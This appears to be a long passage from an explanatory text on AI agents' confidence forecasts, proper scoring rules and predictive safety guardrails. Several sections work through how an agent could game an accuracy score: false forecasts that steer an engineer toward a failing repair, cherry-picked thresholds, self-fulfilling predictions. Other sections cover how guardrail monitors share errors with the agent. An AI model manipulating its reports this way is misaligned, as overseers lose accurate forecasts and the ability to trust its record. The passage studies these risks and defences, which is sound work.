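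The point at which an agent's confidence becomes informative seems to depend on the task. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five open models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. AUROC averaged no more than 0.60 at the halfway point but 0.85 at the last step, far above what Kaddour and colleagues found for reviews of patches. Early confidence was often about a line of search that the agent later dropped for another. The final figure may be high because these questions let an agent compare a candidate answer with the clues, while a reviewer of a patch can't see the hidden tests. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found agents' confidence useful for ranking but too high to read as a probability without recalibration.

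Some models are underconfident instead. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models designed small machine-learning experiments, set a threshold for each result, and estimated the probability that the result would pass. On average, the two Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, gave probabilities that were too low, while the three GPT models and Muse Spark 1.3 gave probabilities that were too high. Other agents ran the experiments, so these forecasts were more about the world than about the forecaster's own competence. In that respect, they resemble the engineer's question about the folder more than forecasts of task success do.

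### Training an agent to forecast its own failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used a scoring rule to train better forecasts. At every step, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote its next action and its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed. Once the attempt was over, its outcome Y, 1 for success and 0 for failure, became the label for all of its steps. In one version of the training, a step with confidence c earned

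r = 1 − (c − Y)² + 0.1 × 4c(1 − c) + 0.2 × f

The first part is the Brier score turned into a reward. The middle term is largest at c = 0.5 and discourages extreme answers. The last adds 0.2 if the model wrote its confidence in a readable format (f = 1). The model made six attempts at each task, and the training strengthened steps that did better than the average of their group:

A = (Y − mean Y) + (r − mean r)

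The first bracket matters because a reward for forecasting alone would favour failing predictably.

The middle term makes the reward no longer proper. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is highest at c = (p + 0.2)/1.4, so an agent with a 5% chance does best by stating 18%. The agent trained this way had an average confidence of 16%, though only about 5% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. Two other versions replaced the term with one that rewards differences from the group's average confidence, and their average confidence was about 8%.

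Hathidara tested four versions on 128 new tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| Success among the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 56% to 66% |
| Attempts that succeeded | 20% | 19% to 20% |

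Hathidara points out that much of the large fall in ECE and Brier score comes from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Steps from successful attempts made up between 4.6% and 5.7% of the total, so a constant forecast at that rate would have had a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the trained agents' scores.

The fourth row concerns *selective execution*, in which an agent goes ahead only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise stops or asks a person. A stricter threshold should raise the success rate but leaves more work undone. Training made the highest confidence in early steps a better sign of success, but it didn't help in choosing which tasks to attempt. Attempting only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence gave a success rate of about 36% before training and 35% to 36% after it. Within the most confident tenth of steps, higher confidence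 didn't reliably mean more success, so Hathidara advises treating high confidence as a single band.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Hathidara also trained the model on recorded attempts in three environments, where AUROC rose much further. But a simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the output, and never saw the agent's confidence, did better than the trained agent in two of them:

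| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and output length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop (simulated shopping) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The formula works because an attempt usually stops when it succeeds, while a failing one can continue until it reaches the step limit. Late steps therefore come mostly from failures, so an agent whose confidence drifts down over time will get a good AUROC even if its confidence doesn't reflect how the task is going. When Hathidara statistically removed the effect of step number and length, the trained agent's AUROC was 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81. Some real signal remained, but it was modest in ALFWorld and TextWorld.

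Differences between tasks can inflate AUROC in the same way. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task ten times each. It predicts an 80% chance of success on every easy attempt and succeeds eight times, and it predicts 20% on every hard attempt and succeeds twice. The agent is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.80, but its predictions don't indicate which attempts at either task will fail. Its scores would be the same if it knew which attempts would fail and didn't report it.

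Hathidara's *within-task* comparison removes these effects:

1. Run each task several times.
2. Keep only the tasks that have both successful and failed attempts.
3. Within each task, compare the confidence of successful and failed attempts at the same step number.
4. Calculate an AUROC for each of these comparisons and average them.

Every comparison is now within the same task at the same stage, so task difficulty and step number can't produce a difference. The agent in the example would score 0.5.

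In ALFWorld, training brought no detectable within-task improvement. Over the first three steps, where step number alone does no better than chance, the within-task AUROC was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 after it. It fell slightly on the tasks that allowed a direct before-and-after comparison, but there were only 7 to 13 of these for each version, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. The agent did learn to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. In TextWorld, the within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.07, but comparison with a control that rewarded only correct formatting left it unclear whether the forecasting reward was responsible. An agent with this training might help the engineer decide which jobs to hand over, but there is little evidence that it could warn that this particular clean-up is going wrong.

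### How a good record can mislead

Even an accurate record can be a bad guide to the next action, most obviously when the tasks change. The agents in OWE-Bench could test their work on example cases, and they expected to score 5.5 points lower on the hidden cases, but they scored about 18 points lower. The drop was worst on two tasks that required a solution to work on new machines or in new regions, where agents forecast scores of 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33. In about half of all runs, the agent mentioned a risk that its work wouldn't generalise, but the forecasts in those runs were just as far off as the rest.

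The agent may also be unable to see the change. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests on the same code, without telling them when one had failed. Claude Opus 5 completed the next request 96% of the time when the code it was building on had no earlier failures, and 61% of the time when it had three or more. A forecast of 96% would be well calibrated for sound code but 35 points too high for code with three or more hidden failures, and the agent would have no obvious reason to lower it.

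**Mixed base rates** make it misleading to compare agents by their raw scores. An event that happens half the time is harder to forecast than one that happens a fifth of the time, and in Kanke's study each model's experiments had a different pass rate. A *skill score* adjusts for this by comparing the Brier score B with that of a constant forecast at the observed rate q:

skill = 1 − B / (q(1 − q))

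The table applies it to the rates and scores that Kanke reports.

| Model | Experiments that passed | Brier score | Constant forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 | 25% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 | 20% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 | −22% |

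GPT-6.1 Sol has a clearly better Brier score than Claude Opus 5.5, but their skill is the same. GPT-6 Luna would have scored better by predicting a 29% chance of passing for every experiment. That constant forecast has an unfair advantage because it is based on the actual pass rate, which the models didn't have in advance, so these figures slightly understate how well the models can predict.

**An agent that picks the events it will be scored on** can improve its record without forecasting any better. In Kanke's study, four sets of proposals included a test of the same hypothesis about a language model's errors. Three of the tests required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 points and failed. All the reviewers read all four results as supporting the hypothesis. Nothing suggests that the models chose thresholds to improve their records, but an agent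 rewarded for its record would have a reason to.

Trivial predictions can inflate these scores, as they can simple accuracy. The agent that gave 100 actions a 90% chance and saw 70 succeed could add 900 predictions, each at 99%, that a deleted folder will be gone after the command runs. If 891 of these come true, its Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.03 and its ECE from 0.20 to 0.02. Even its AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.85, because the trivial predictions rank above the difficult ones and nearly always come true. The engineer can prevent this by deciding which events count before the agent makes any predictions and by scoring each kind of event separately. A separate table for broken jobs would still show that the agent was 20 points too confident.

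## Predictions whose outcome is never seen

If an engineer lets an agent delete a folder instead of compressing some logs, nobody can check the agent's prediction of what compressing the logs would have done. Keeping more records doesn't help, because they can only include the outcomes of actions the agent took.

Because of this gap, an agent can also score higher by giving a false forecast. Suppose a build is broken and has two possible repairs. Repair A works with probability 0.6 and repair B with 0.1. The agent knows this, and the engineer tries whichever repair has the higher forecast. The agent's score is 1 − (p − Y)², the Brier score subtracted from 1 so that higher is better.

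- If the agent reports 0.6 and 0.1, the engineer tries A. The expected score is 0.6 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.76.
- If the agent reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the engineer tries B. The expected score is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.91.

The agent scores better by steering the engineer to repair B, which will probably fail, because failure is easier to predict. Its record will also look well calibrated, since it gives B a 10% chance of working and, over many such cases, about 10% of the repairs work. Its false forecast for A is never tested because the engineer doesn't try A.

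Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Chen and Kash, in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011), credit them with proving that if a fixed rule turns forecasts into a choice, no way of scoring the forecasts can make honesty about every action strictly the best policy. For example, two agents might disagree only about an action that the engineer would pass over in either case. If both report honestly, the engineer takes the same action, and both agents expect the same results from it. If one report had a higher expected score, both agents would prefer to submit it, and one of them would be lying.

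Othman and Sandholm's own score offers a weaker guarantee. It gives 2p − p² if the action succeeds and −p² if it fails. This equals Y − (p − Y)², or one point for success minus the usual penalty for inaccuracy. An honest agent with a true chance q expects q². In the example, the agent now expects 0.36 from honesty and 0.01 from steering the engineer to B. Chen and Kash call such a score *quasi-strictly proper*, meaning that the agent loses by misreporting the action the engineer takes but can misreport the others without penalty as long as the choice stays the same. It could put B at 59%, which would mislead an engineer who wanted a fallback. Because the score rewards success, it also needs a definition of success that includes side effects.

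*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways an agent could learn to exploit an accuracy score without anyone intending it. A model might search over possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep the models with the best records, including those that got them by steering outcomes. A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once its forecasts can affect what happens.

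### Taking every action some of the time

Honesty about every action becomes the best policy if the engineer gives every action some chance of happening. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how to build the score:

1. Collect a forecast for each action.
2. Give each action a probability t above zero, and draw one at random.
3. Score the forecast for that action in the usual way, and divide the score by t.

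If s is the expected ordinary score for an action, that action contributes t × (s/t) = s to the expected total. Because t cancels out, the agent expects the same total as if the engineer had tried every action and scored every forecast, and it gains nothing by changing t. In the example, honest forecasts give an expected total of 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67. Reporting 0.05 for A lowers A's part to 0.76 − 0.55², or about 0.46, and the total to 1.37.

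Chen and colleagues compare the engineer to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know the assistant won't mark. If every question has some chance of being marked, and the assistant gives more weight to those that are rarely picked, students have reason to work on them all. The engineer can even read the forecasts before setting each action's chance of being chosen, provided that every action has some chance and the choice is random.

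The drawback is that the engineer sometimes takes an action that looks worse. The table shows this drawback for the two repairs, with an honest agent whose expected score is always 1.67.

| Chance of trying B | Chance that the repair works | Weight on B's score | Standard deviation of one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 10 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 59.5% | 100 | 9.3 |
| 0.1% | 59.95% | 1,000 | 30 |

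Exploring less causes fewer failed repairs but makes the scores much noisier. At an exploration rate of 0.1%, the engineer tries B about once in a thousand decisions, and that one result is weighted a thousandfold, so the engineer would need a very long record to tell an honest agent from a dishonest one.

Failed repairs are tolerable because the engineer can try again, but a deleted live database may be gone for good. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions a day, and each time one option is a command that would destroy the database. If the engineer takes that option 0.1% of the time, there is a 45% chance of losing the database within 30 days. Excluding the command from the random choice avoids this risk, but then the agent has no incentive to predict the command's effects honestly, and that is the most important prediction. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently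 bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

Where mistakes do little harm, the method may be practical. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used scores of this kind to train several simulated agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision. The engineer could also ask a single expert to recommend an action. Chen and colleagues show that this can work without randomness for many kinds of preference, but a recommendation contains no forecast to check.

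### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's method needs at least two forecasters. Each one's score is its own accuracy on the action taken, minus the average accuracy of the others. For two forecasters, where s is any strictly proper score:

S₁ = s(p₁, Y) − s(p₂, Y)

The two scores always sum to zero. Moving the engineer to a more predictable action makes both forecasters more accurate, so neither gains from the move itself.

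Suppose the engineer takes the higher of the two forecasts for each repair, then tries the repair with the higher result. If both forecasters falsely put A at 5%, the engineer tries B and both get a net score of zero. But either forecaster can now gain by truthfully reporting 60% for A. The engineer then tries A, and the truthful forecaster expects to score 0.76 against the other's 0.46, a net gain of 0.30. If a forecaster instead overstates B at 90%, the engineer tries B, and that forecaster expects to score 0.64 less than an honest rival.

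Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a set of reports from which no forecaster gains by deviating alone) the engineer's preferred action goes ahead and all the forecasts for it are honest. Hudson also shows that among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can guarantee this. Unlike a score that rewards success, this score doesn't require the engineer to put values on outcomes in advance. Forecasters still have only a weak incentive to be honest about the other actions, but the engineer can strengthen it by choosing at random among acceptable actions and excluding catastrophic ones.

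The theorem makes the strong assumption that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose two forecasters both know that A works 60% of the time, but only the first knows that B works 10% of the time. The second believes B works 50% of the time and reports honestly. The engineer averages the forecasts, a rule that Hudson proves safe for two forecasters who share the truth. If the first forecaster is also honest, the engineer tries A and both score zero. If the first instead reports 0% for A and 11% for B, the averages are 30% and 30.5%, so the engineer tries B. The first forecaster then expects to win by 0.16, because it knows more about B than its rival does.

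Identical reports always score zero, so two copies of one model that settle on the same false forecast are not penalized. This outcome is excluded from Hudson's equilibrium only because each forecaster treats the other's report as fixed.

Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training rewarded models for influencing which action the decision-maker chose. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When the models competed for zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results kept improving. The same happened when the competing forecasts differed somewhat because they came from randomly thinned versions of one network, which is mild evidence that the method can work when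 forecasts disagree. Hudson built the incentive to manipulate into the training, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

All of these scores also depend on an outcome that the agent cannot influence through its report. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, studies what happens when it can, for instance because a language model reads the agent's explanation before judging whether the repair worked. Honesty remains the best policy if

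γ > D + 2Lε

Here γ is what the agent gains from honesty under a perfect judge, D is its own stake in the decision, L is the most its reward can vary with the verdict, and ε is the most its report can shift the probability of any verdict. If the agent gains 0.3 from honesty, its reward varies by at most 1 and it has no stake in the decision, the report must shift the probability of any verdict by less than 15 percentage points. Larger rewards can outweigh the agent's stake, but they don't offset the report's influence on the judge, because doubling the rewards doubles both γ and L.

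### Trying the rejected action in a sandbox

If the engineer can run both repairs in isolated copies of the system, they can observe the outcome of each and check both forecasts. The agent's expected total is again 1.67 if it reports honestly and 1.37 if it gives the false report. This method requires no random choices in the live system and avoids the noise from large weights. For an irreversible action, isolated copies are often the only way to observe the outcome.

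The agent then has a reason to predict what will happen in the sandbox, which may differ from what would happen in the live system. If the sandbox leaves out the monthly packaging job, an agent that knows about the job scores worse for mentioning it. It is also hard to reproduce 35 days of activity unless the engineer can speed up the clock and trigger every scheduled job.

The engineer can test the copy by also running the chosen actions in it and comparing the results with what happens live. If the results agree in 97 of 100 cases, the engineer has reason to use the copy for similar actions, but much less reason to rely on it for actions the agent rejects, especially if the agent rejects them because they touch parts of the system that the copy leaves out.

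### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can affect an outcome even when nobody has asked the agent to compare actions. Suppose an agent forecasts the probability that an old build server will fail this month. If the forecast is above 50%, the engineer stops maintaining the server, which then has a 95% chance of failing. Otherwise the engineer keeps maintaining it, and the chance of failure is 10%.

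Forecasts of a 95% and a 10% chance of failure are both correct here, because each leads to the conditions that make it true. The 95% forecast is *self-fulfilling* with a bad result, but it has the better expected Brier score (0.0475 against 0.09, where lower is better). An agent rewarded for accuracy therefore does better by forecasting the failure and helping to cause it.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a forecast correct if it equals the distribution of outcomes that results from announcing it. Sometimes no correct forecast exists. In their example, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Cases are low with distancing and high without it, so a forecast above 50% is followed by few cases, and a forecast of 50% or less is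 followed by many.

Asking for a separate forecast for each possible action solves this. A forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the policymakers do. For the server, the agent would report a 10% chance of failure with maintenance and a 95% chance without it, and making the forecast would not change either probability.

This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action named in the question. A worrying forecast might lead the engineer to check the scheduled jobs before deleting the folder, which changes the chance of a failed job even though the action is still "delete the folder". The question has to specify such precautions, for example by asking about deletion with and without that check.

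Boeken and colleagues also distinguish two ways for such a set of forecasts to be correct. It is *observationally correct* if it is right about every action that has some chance of happening once the forecasts are known. It is *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the actions that then have no chance of happening. Only B could happen for the agent that put A at 5% and B at 10%. The agent was right about B, so its forecasts were observationally correct, but it was wrong about A, so they were not counterfactually correct. A record of outcomes can support only a claim of observational correctness, and the forecasts help determine which actions that claim covers.

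Asking for a forecast per action makes correct answers possible, but it doesn't make them pay. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the scorer assumes nothing about how forecasts lead to actions, ordinary accuracy scores can't guarantee even observational correctness. One of their remedies is to remove the part of the score that rewards predictability. The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and steering toward B pays because q(1 − q) is smaller for B. If the engineer has n comparable outcomes of the same action, of which a share m succeeded, this formula estimates the first part alone:

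(p − m)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

If an agent forecasts a 90% chance of success and 7 of 10 repairs work, the estimate is 0.04 − 0.023, or about 0.017. An honest agent now expects an estimate of zero whichever repair the engineer tries, so it gains nothing by lying about A, though it also loses nothing if the engineer never tries A. The method also needs at least two comparable outcomes for each action that occurs, which an engineer is unlikely to have for an unusual deletion.

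### Checks that need no outcome

Forecasts for actions nobody takes can still contradict one another. A *coherence check* tests whether any single set of probabilities could produce all the agent's answers.

The simplest check is that the probabilities of results that exclude one another, and cover every possibility, must sum to one. Another check brings in the action not taken. If D means that the engineer deletes the folder and F means that a scheduled job fails, then

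P(F) = P(F | D) × P(D) + P(F | not D) × P(not D)

The agent's record for the folder lists an 8% chance of a failed job with the deletion and 6% without it. Suppose the agent also gives a 70% chance that the engineer will go ahead. Its overall forecast of a failed job must then be 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 6% = 7.4%. If it says 12% when asked directly, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. If the other three are right, the chance without the deletion would have to be about 21%, not 6%. The engineer can't tell from this check which number is wrong, but has a reason to ask about the action that won't be taken.

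Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found contradictions like this in real forecasts. They showed models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events on the next day, each in a separate session. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that the return would fall between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 38.33% for between 0 and 1, and 81.67% for between −1 and 1. The first two ranges make up the third, but their probabilities add up to 78.33%, which is 3.34 points lower.

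Anyone who could bet at those prices would have a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. Buying a bet on each part costs 0.7833, and selling a bet on the whole brings in 0.8167. The payouts cancel, leaving a certain profit of 0.0334. Andrews and Sarkar divide the largest such profit by the total staked, here three bets, which gives 0.011. This is also the smallest error that could explain the contradiction, because changing all three forecasts by 1.1 points makes them coherent and changing each by less does not.

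The fifteen models tested included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while the Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

An agent's measured incoherence depends heavily on how the checker asks the questions. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. Irrelevant notes could raise it roughly tenfold. One of the most harmful notes was that the person asking knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%, and even a remark that a phone battery was at 70% made the incoherence significantly worse. Random variation explains little of this, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. A checker looking for contradictions should therefore put each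 question to a separate copy of the agent, because an agent that sees all the questions together can make its answers consistent. That may improve the answers, but it makes the test less revealing.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared ten kinds of check on questions about real events. They counted a check as failed when the forecasts contradicted each other at least as badly as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that newer ones have since overtaken, failed the check on an event and its opposite in 58% of cases based on forecasting-site questions and 52% of those based on news. It failed the check on averages of conditional forecasts in 47% and 45% of cases, respectively.

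Some checks tracked accuracy much more closely than others. Across the models, violations of the rule P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions. For the averaging rule, the correlations were 0.20 and −0.11. Better models may be better at both coherence and forecasting, so even a high correlation doesn't mean that removing contradictions will improve a forecast. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the forecasts became more consistent with those rules but not reliably more accurate.

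A forecaster can easily be coherent without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster answering 50% to every question passes several of the checks, including the averaging rule. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and whose forecasts are perfectly coherent.

Coherence checks would also miss the lie about the two repairs. No rule of probability connects the chance that A works if the engineer tries it with the chance that B works if the engineer tries B instead, so 5% and 10% are as coherent as 60% and 10%. Further questions about A might expose the lie, such as how likely each possible cause of the broken build is and how often A would fix that cause. But an agent that reasons as though A had a 5% chance of working could answer them all without contradicting itself.

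## Asking a second model to predict the consequences

A second model might expose the agent's false 5% forecast for repair A. If it examined the same broken build and gave A a 60% chance, the engineer would have a reason to investigate before trying either repair. A predictive guardrail routinely gets a second forecast like this and can also stop an action.

### The loop

1. The agent proposes an action but doesn't carry it out yet.
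2. A consequence model receives the proposal, the current state of the system and a set of safety rules. It predicts what the action will do and how risky that is.
3. A fixed rule compares the risk with a threshold and lets the action through if the risk is low enough.
4. Otherwise the guardrail returns the proposal with an explanation, and the agent revises it. Every revision gets a new prediction, up to a maximum number of attempts.
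5. A log that the agent can't edit stores each proposal, prediction and verdict, and later the outcome.

The engineer can use the log to find dangerous actions that the guardrail let through, but has to run some of the blocked actions in a sandbox to find harmless ones.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, built a guardrail of this kind, SafePred, for agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard. Its consequence model receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and its last few steps. It makes a short-term prediction of what the screen will show immediately after the action, and a long-term prediction of the effect on the whole task, such as whether the action creates an obstacle that nobody can undo. It makes the long-term prediction without simulating each screen in between, because errors build up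 when a model predicts from its own predictions. It also lists any rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is above 0.7, the agent has to revise both the action and its plan.

In one test, the agent had to write and try out a script that made the home directory read-only. It proposed running the script with administrator rights. SafePred predicted that, in the short term, a password prompt would appear and the agent would type the word "password" into it. In the long term, it predicted that the login would fail and block the task. Its risk assessment added that the made-up password could end up in logs. The action scored 0.8, so SafePred blocked it. On its next attempt, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user.

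The table compares an agent running with SafePred, with HarmonyGuard, and with no guardrail. HarmonyGuard checks actions against the rules without predicting their later effects. The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and both guardrails used Qwen3-Max. OS-Harm is a set of desktop tasks, and WASP is a set of web tasks in which attackers have planted malicious instructions.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed |
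|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

These are large improvements, but they say little about delayed harm, which is the reason for making long-term predictions. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risks. The agent already followed the rules on 41 of them without a guardrail, so SafePred could improve on only three. It did so on all three, but so did a general safety prompt, although the agent then completed just one of the 44 tasks. With SafePred the agent apparently completed 11, against 10 with no guardrail. (The published figure for these tasks is 35%, but that repeats the overall rate, and the other totals imply 25%.)

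The rise in completed tasks may also have little to do with predicting harm. One of SafePred's rules requires every action to help with the task, so the guardrail also blocks unproductive actions. When an agent kept reopening the same bookmark menu, SafePred also rated the action's risk at 0.8 and suggested another approach. When the guardrails only had to label recorded steps from WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%.

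### How independent is the second model?

The cheapest model to use as a second predictor is the agent's own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that such a model's ratings depend heavily on where the model sees the action. In a coding test, a model that rated its own patches in a new conversation separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the model rated a patch later in the conversation where it had written it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Just telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference. In the coding tests, the bias mostly disappeared when models rated patches by other models, so someone who tests the predictor only on another agent's actions could miss it.

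A new conversation doesn't remove blind spots that come from training. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, in new conversations and without knowing which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5. At those ratios, a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

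Even models from different developers share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, as did more accurate models, regardless of developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement between models that were both wrong. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions in that study correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

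Exam questions are only a rough guide to predictions about actions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) studied forecasts of real events and found that the errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models behave like a single forecaster with some noise. But this measure is misleading, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who each pick a random number between 0 and 1 have errors that correlate at 0.75 for events that happen half the time.

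*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a checker has to measure independence on the particular pair of models, because companies that are independent of each other may still use the same model or training data. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, provide a suitable measure. For plain verdicts of safe or unsafe, it reduces to

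k = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Here c is the share of cases in which the two models are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose the agent and the guardrail are each right 90% of the time. Then e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If c is 0.94, k is 0.67, and both models are wrong in 7% of cases instead of 1%. The guardrail therefore catches only three in ten of the agent's mistakes. The cases should include the agent's real mistakes because, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out, a verifier can be excellent on random errors but miss the ones that a particular model tends to make.

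The two models can also fail together because they have the same information. If neither knows about the monthly packaging job, replacing one of them with a model from another developer won't help, but giving the second model the scheduler's list of jobs might. Sharing the agent's reasoning with the second model, as SafePred does with its consequence model, could make matters worse, since a persuasive argument for an action may mislead that model too.

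A different model can still be worth adding. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently produced. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions found 43% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A lightweight model from another developer did no better than the original model. The study was small, and Song couldn't verify all the records of the same-model reviews.

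### Three levels of involvement

A second prediction prevents harm only if it is right and something acts on it. Guardrail studies usually report only the final safety results, which don't reveal whether either condition held. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, investigated the two conditions separately, after comparing three set-ups:

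- **No prediction:** the agent acts on its own judgement.
- **Optional prediction:** the agent may ask a consequence model about a proposed action and may ignore the answer.
- **Compulsory prediction:** a gate checks proposed actions and returns risky ones for revision, as in SafePred.

The experiments covered four models in two environments. HarnessAudit has digital workflows that limit which tools, files and information the agent may use, and IS-Bench has simulated household tasks. Each model also served as its own consequence model. The table gives the results with no, optional and compulsory prediction, in that order. The workflow figures are scores out of 100, and the household figures are percentages of runs.

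| Model | Workflow safety | Workflow completion | Household tasks completed | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
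| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

The gate made all four models safer in the workflows, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points. GLM's safety improved the most, but its completion fell by 8.4 points. In the household tasks, the gate raised Gemini's rate of safe completion by 12.6 points but lowered it for the other three models, by up to 7.1 points. Changes of two points or less may be noise, because Qwen's workflow safety without predictions was 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4 in three separate comparisons.

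The gate improved workflow safety less when another model made the predictions for Qwen. It raised safety by 8.3 points with Qwen's own predictions, 2.7 points with Gemini-3.7-Flash's, and 3.7 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

Agents made poor use of optional predictions. They requested at least one in 25% to 47% of workflow runs and in no more than 16% of household runs. Qian and colleagues also found that agents rarely requested previews. In the workflows, agents took a different action from the one they had proposed after about nine in ten consultations, but Zhao and colleagues recorded unsafe-to-safe correction rates of only 0% to 20%. Sometimes a prediction only supported what the agent already planned to do. In one case, an agent had drafted a compliance report and asked about the risk of filing it. The consequence model found no violations and the agent filed the report, but the benchmark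 recorded a breach of an access rule.

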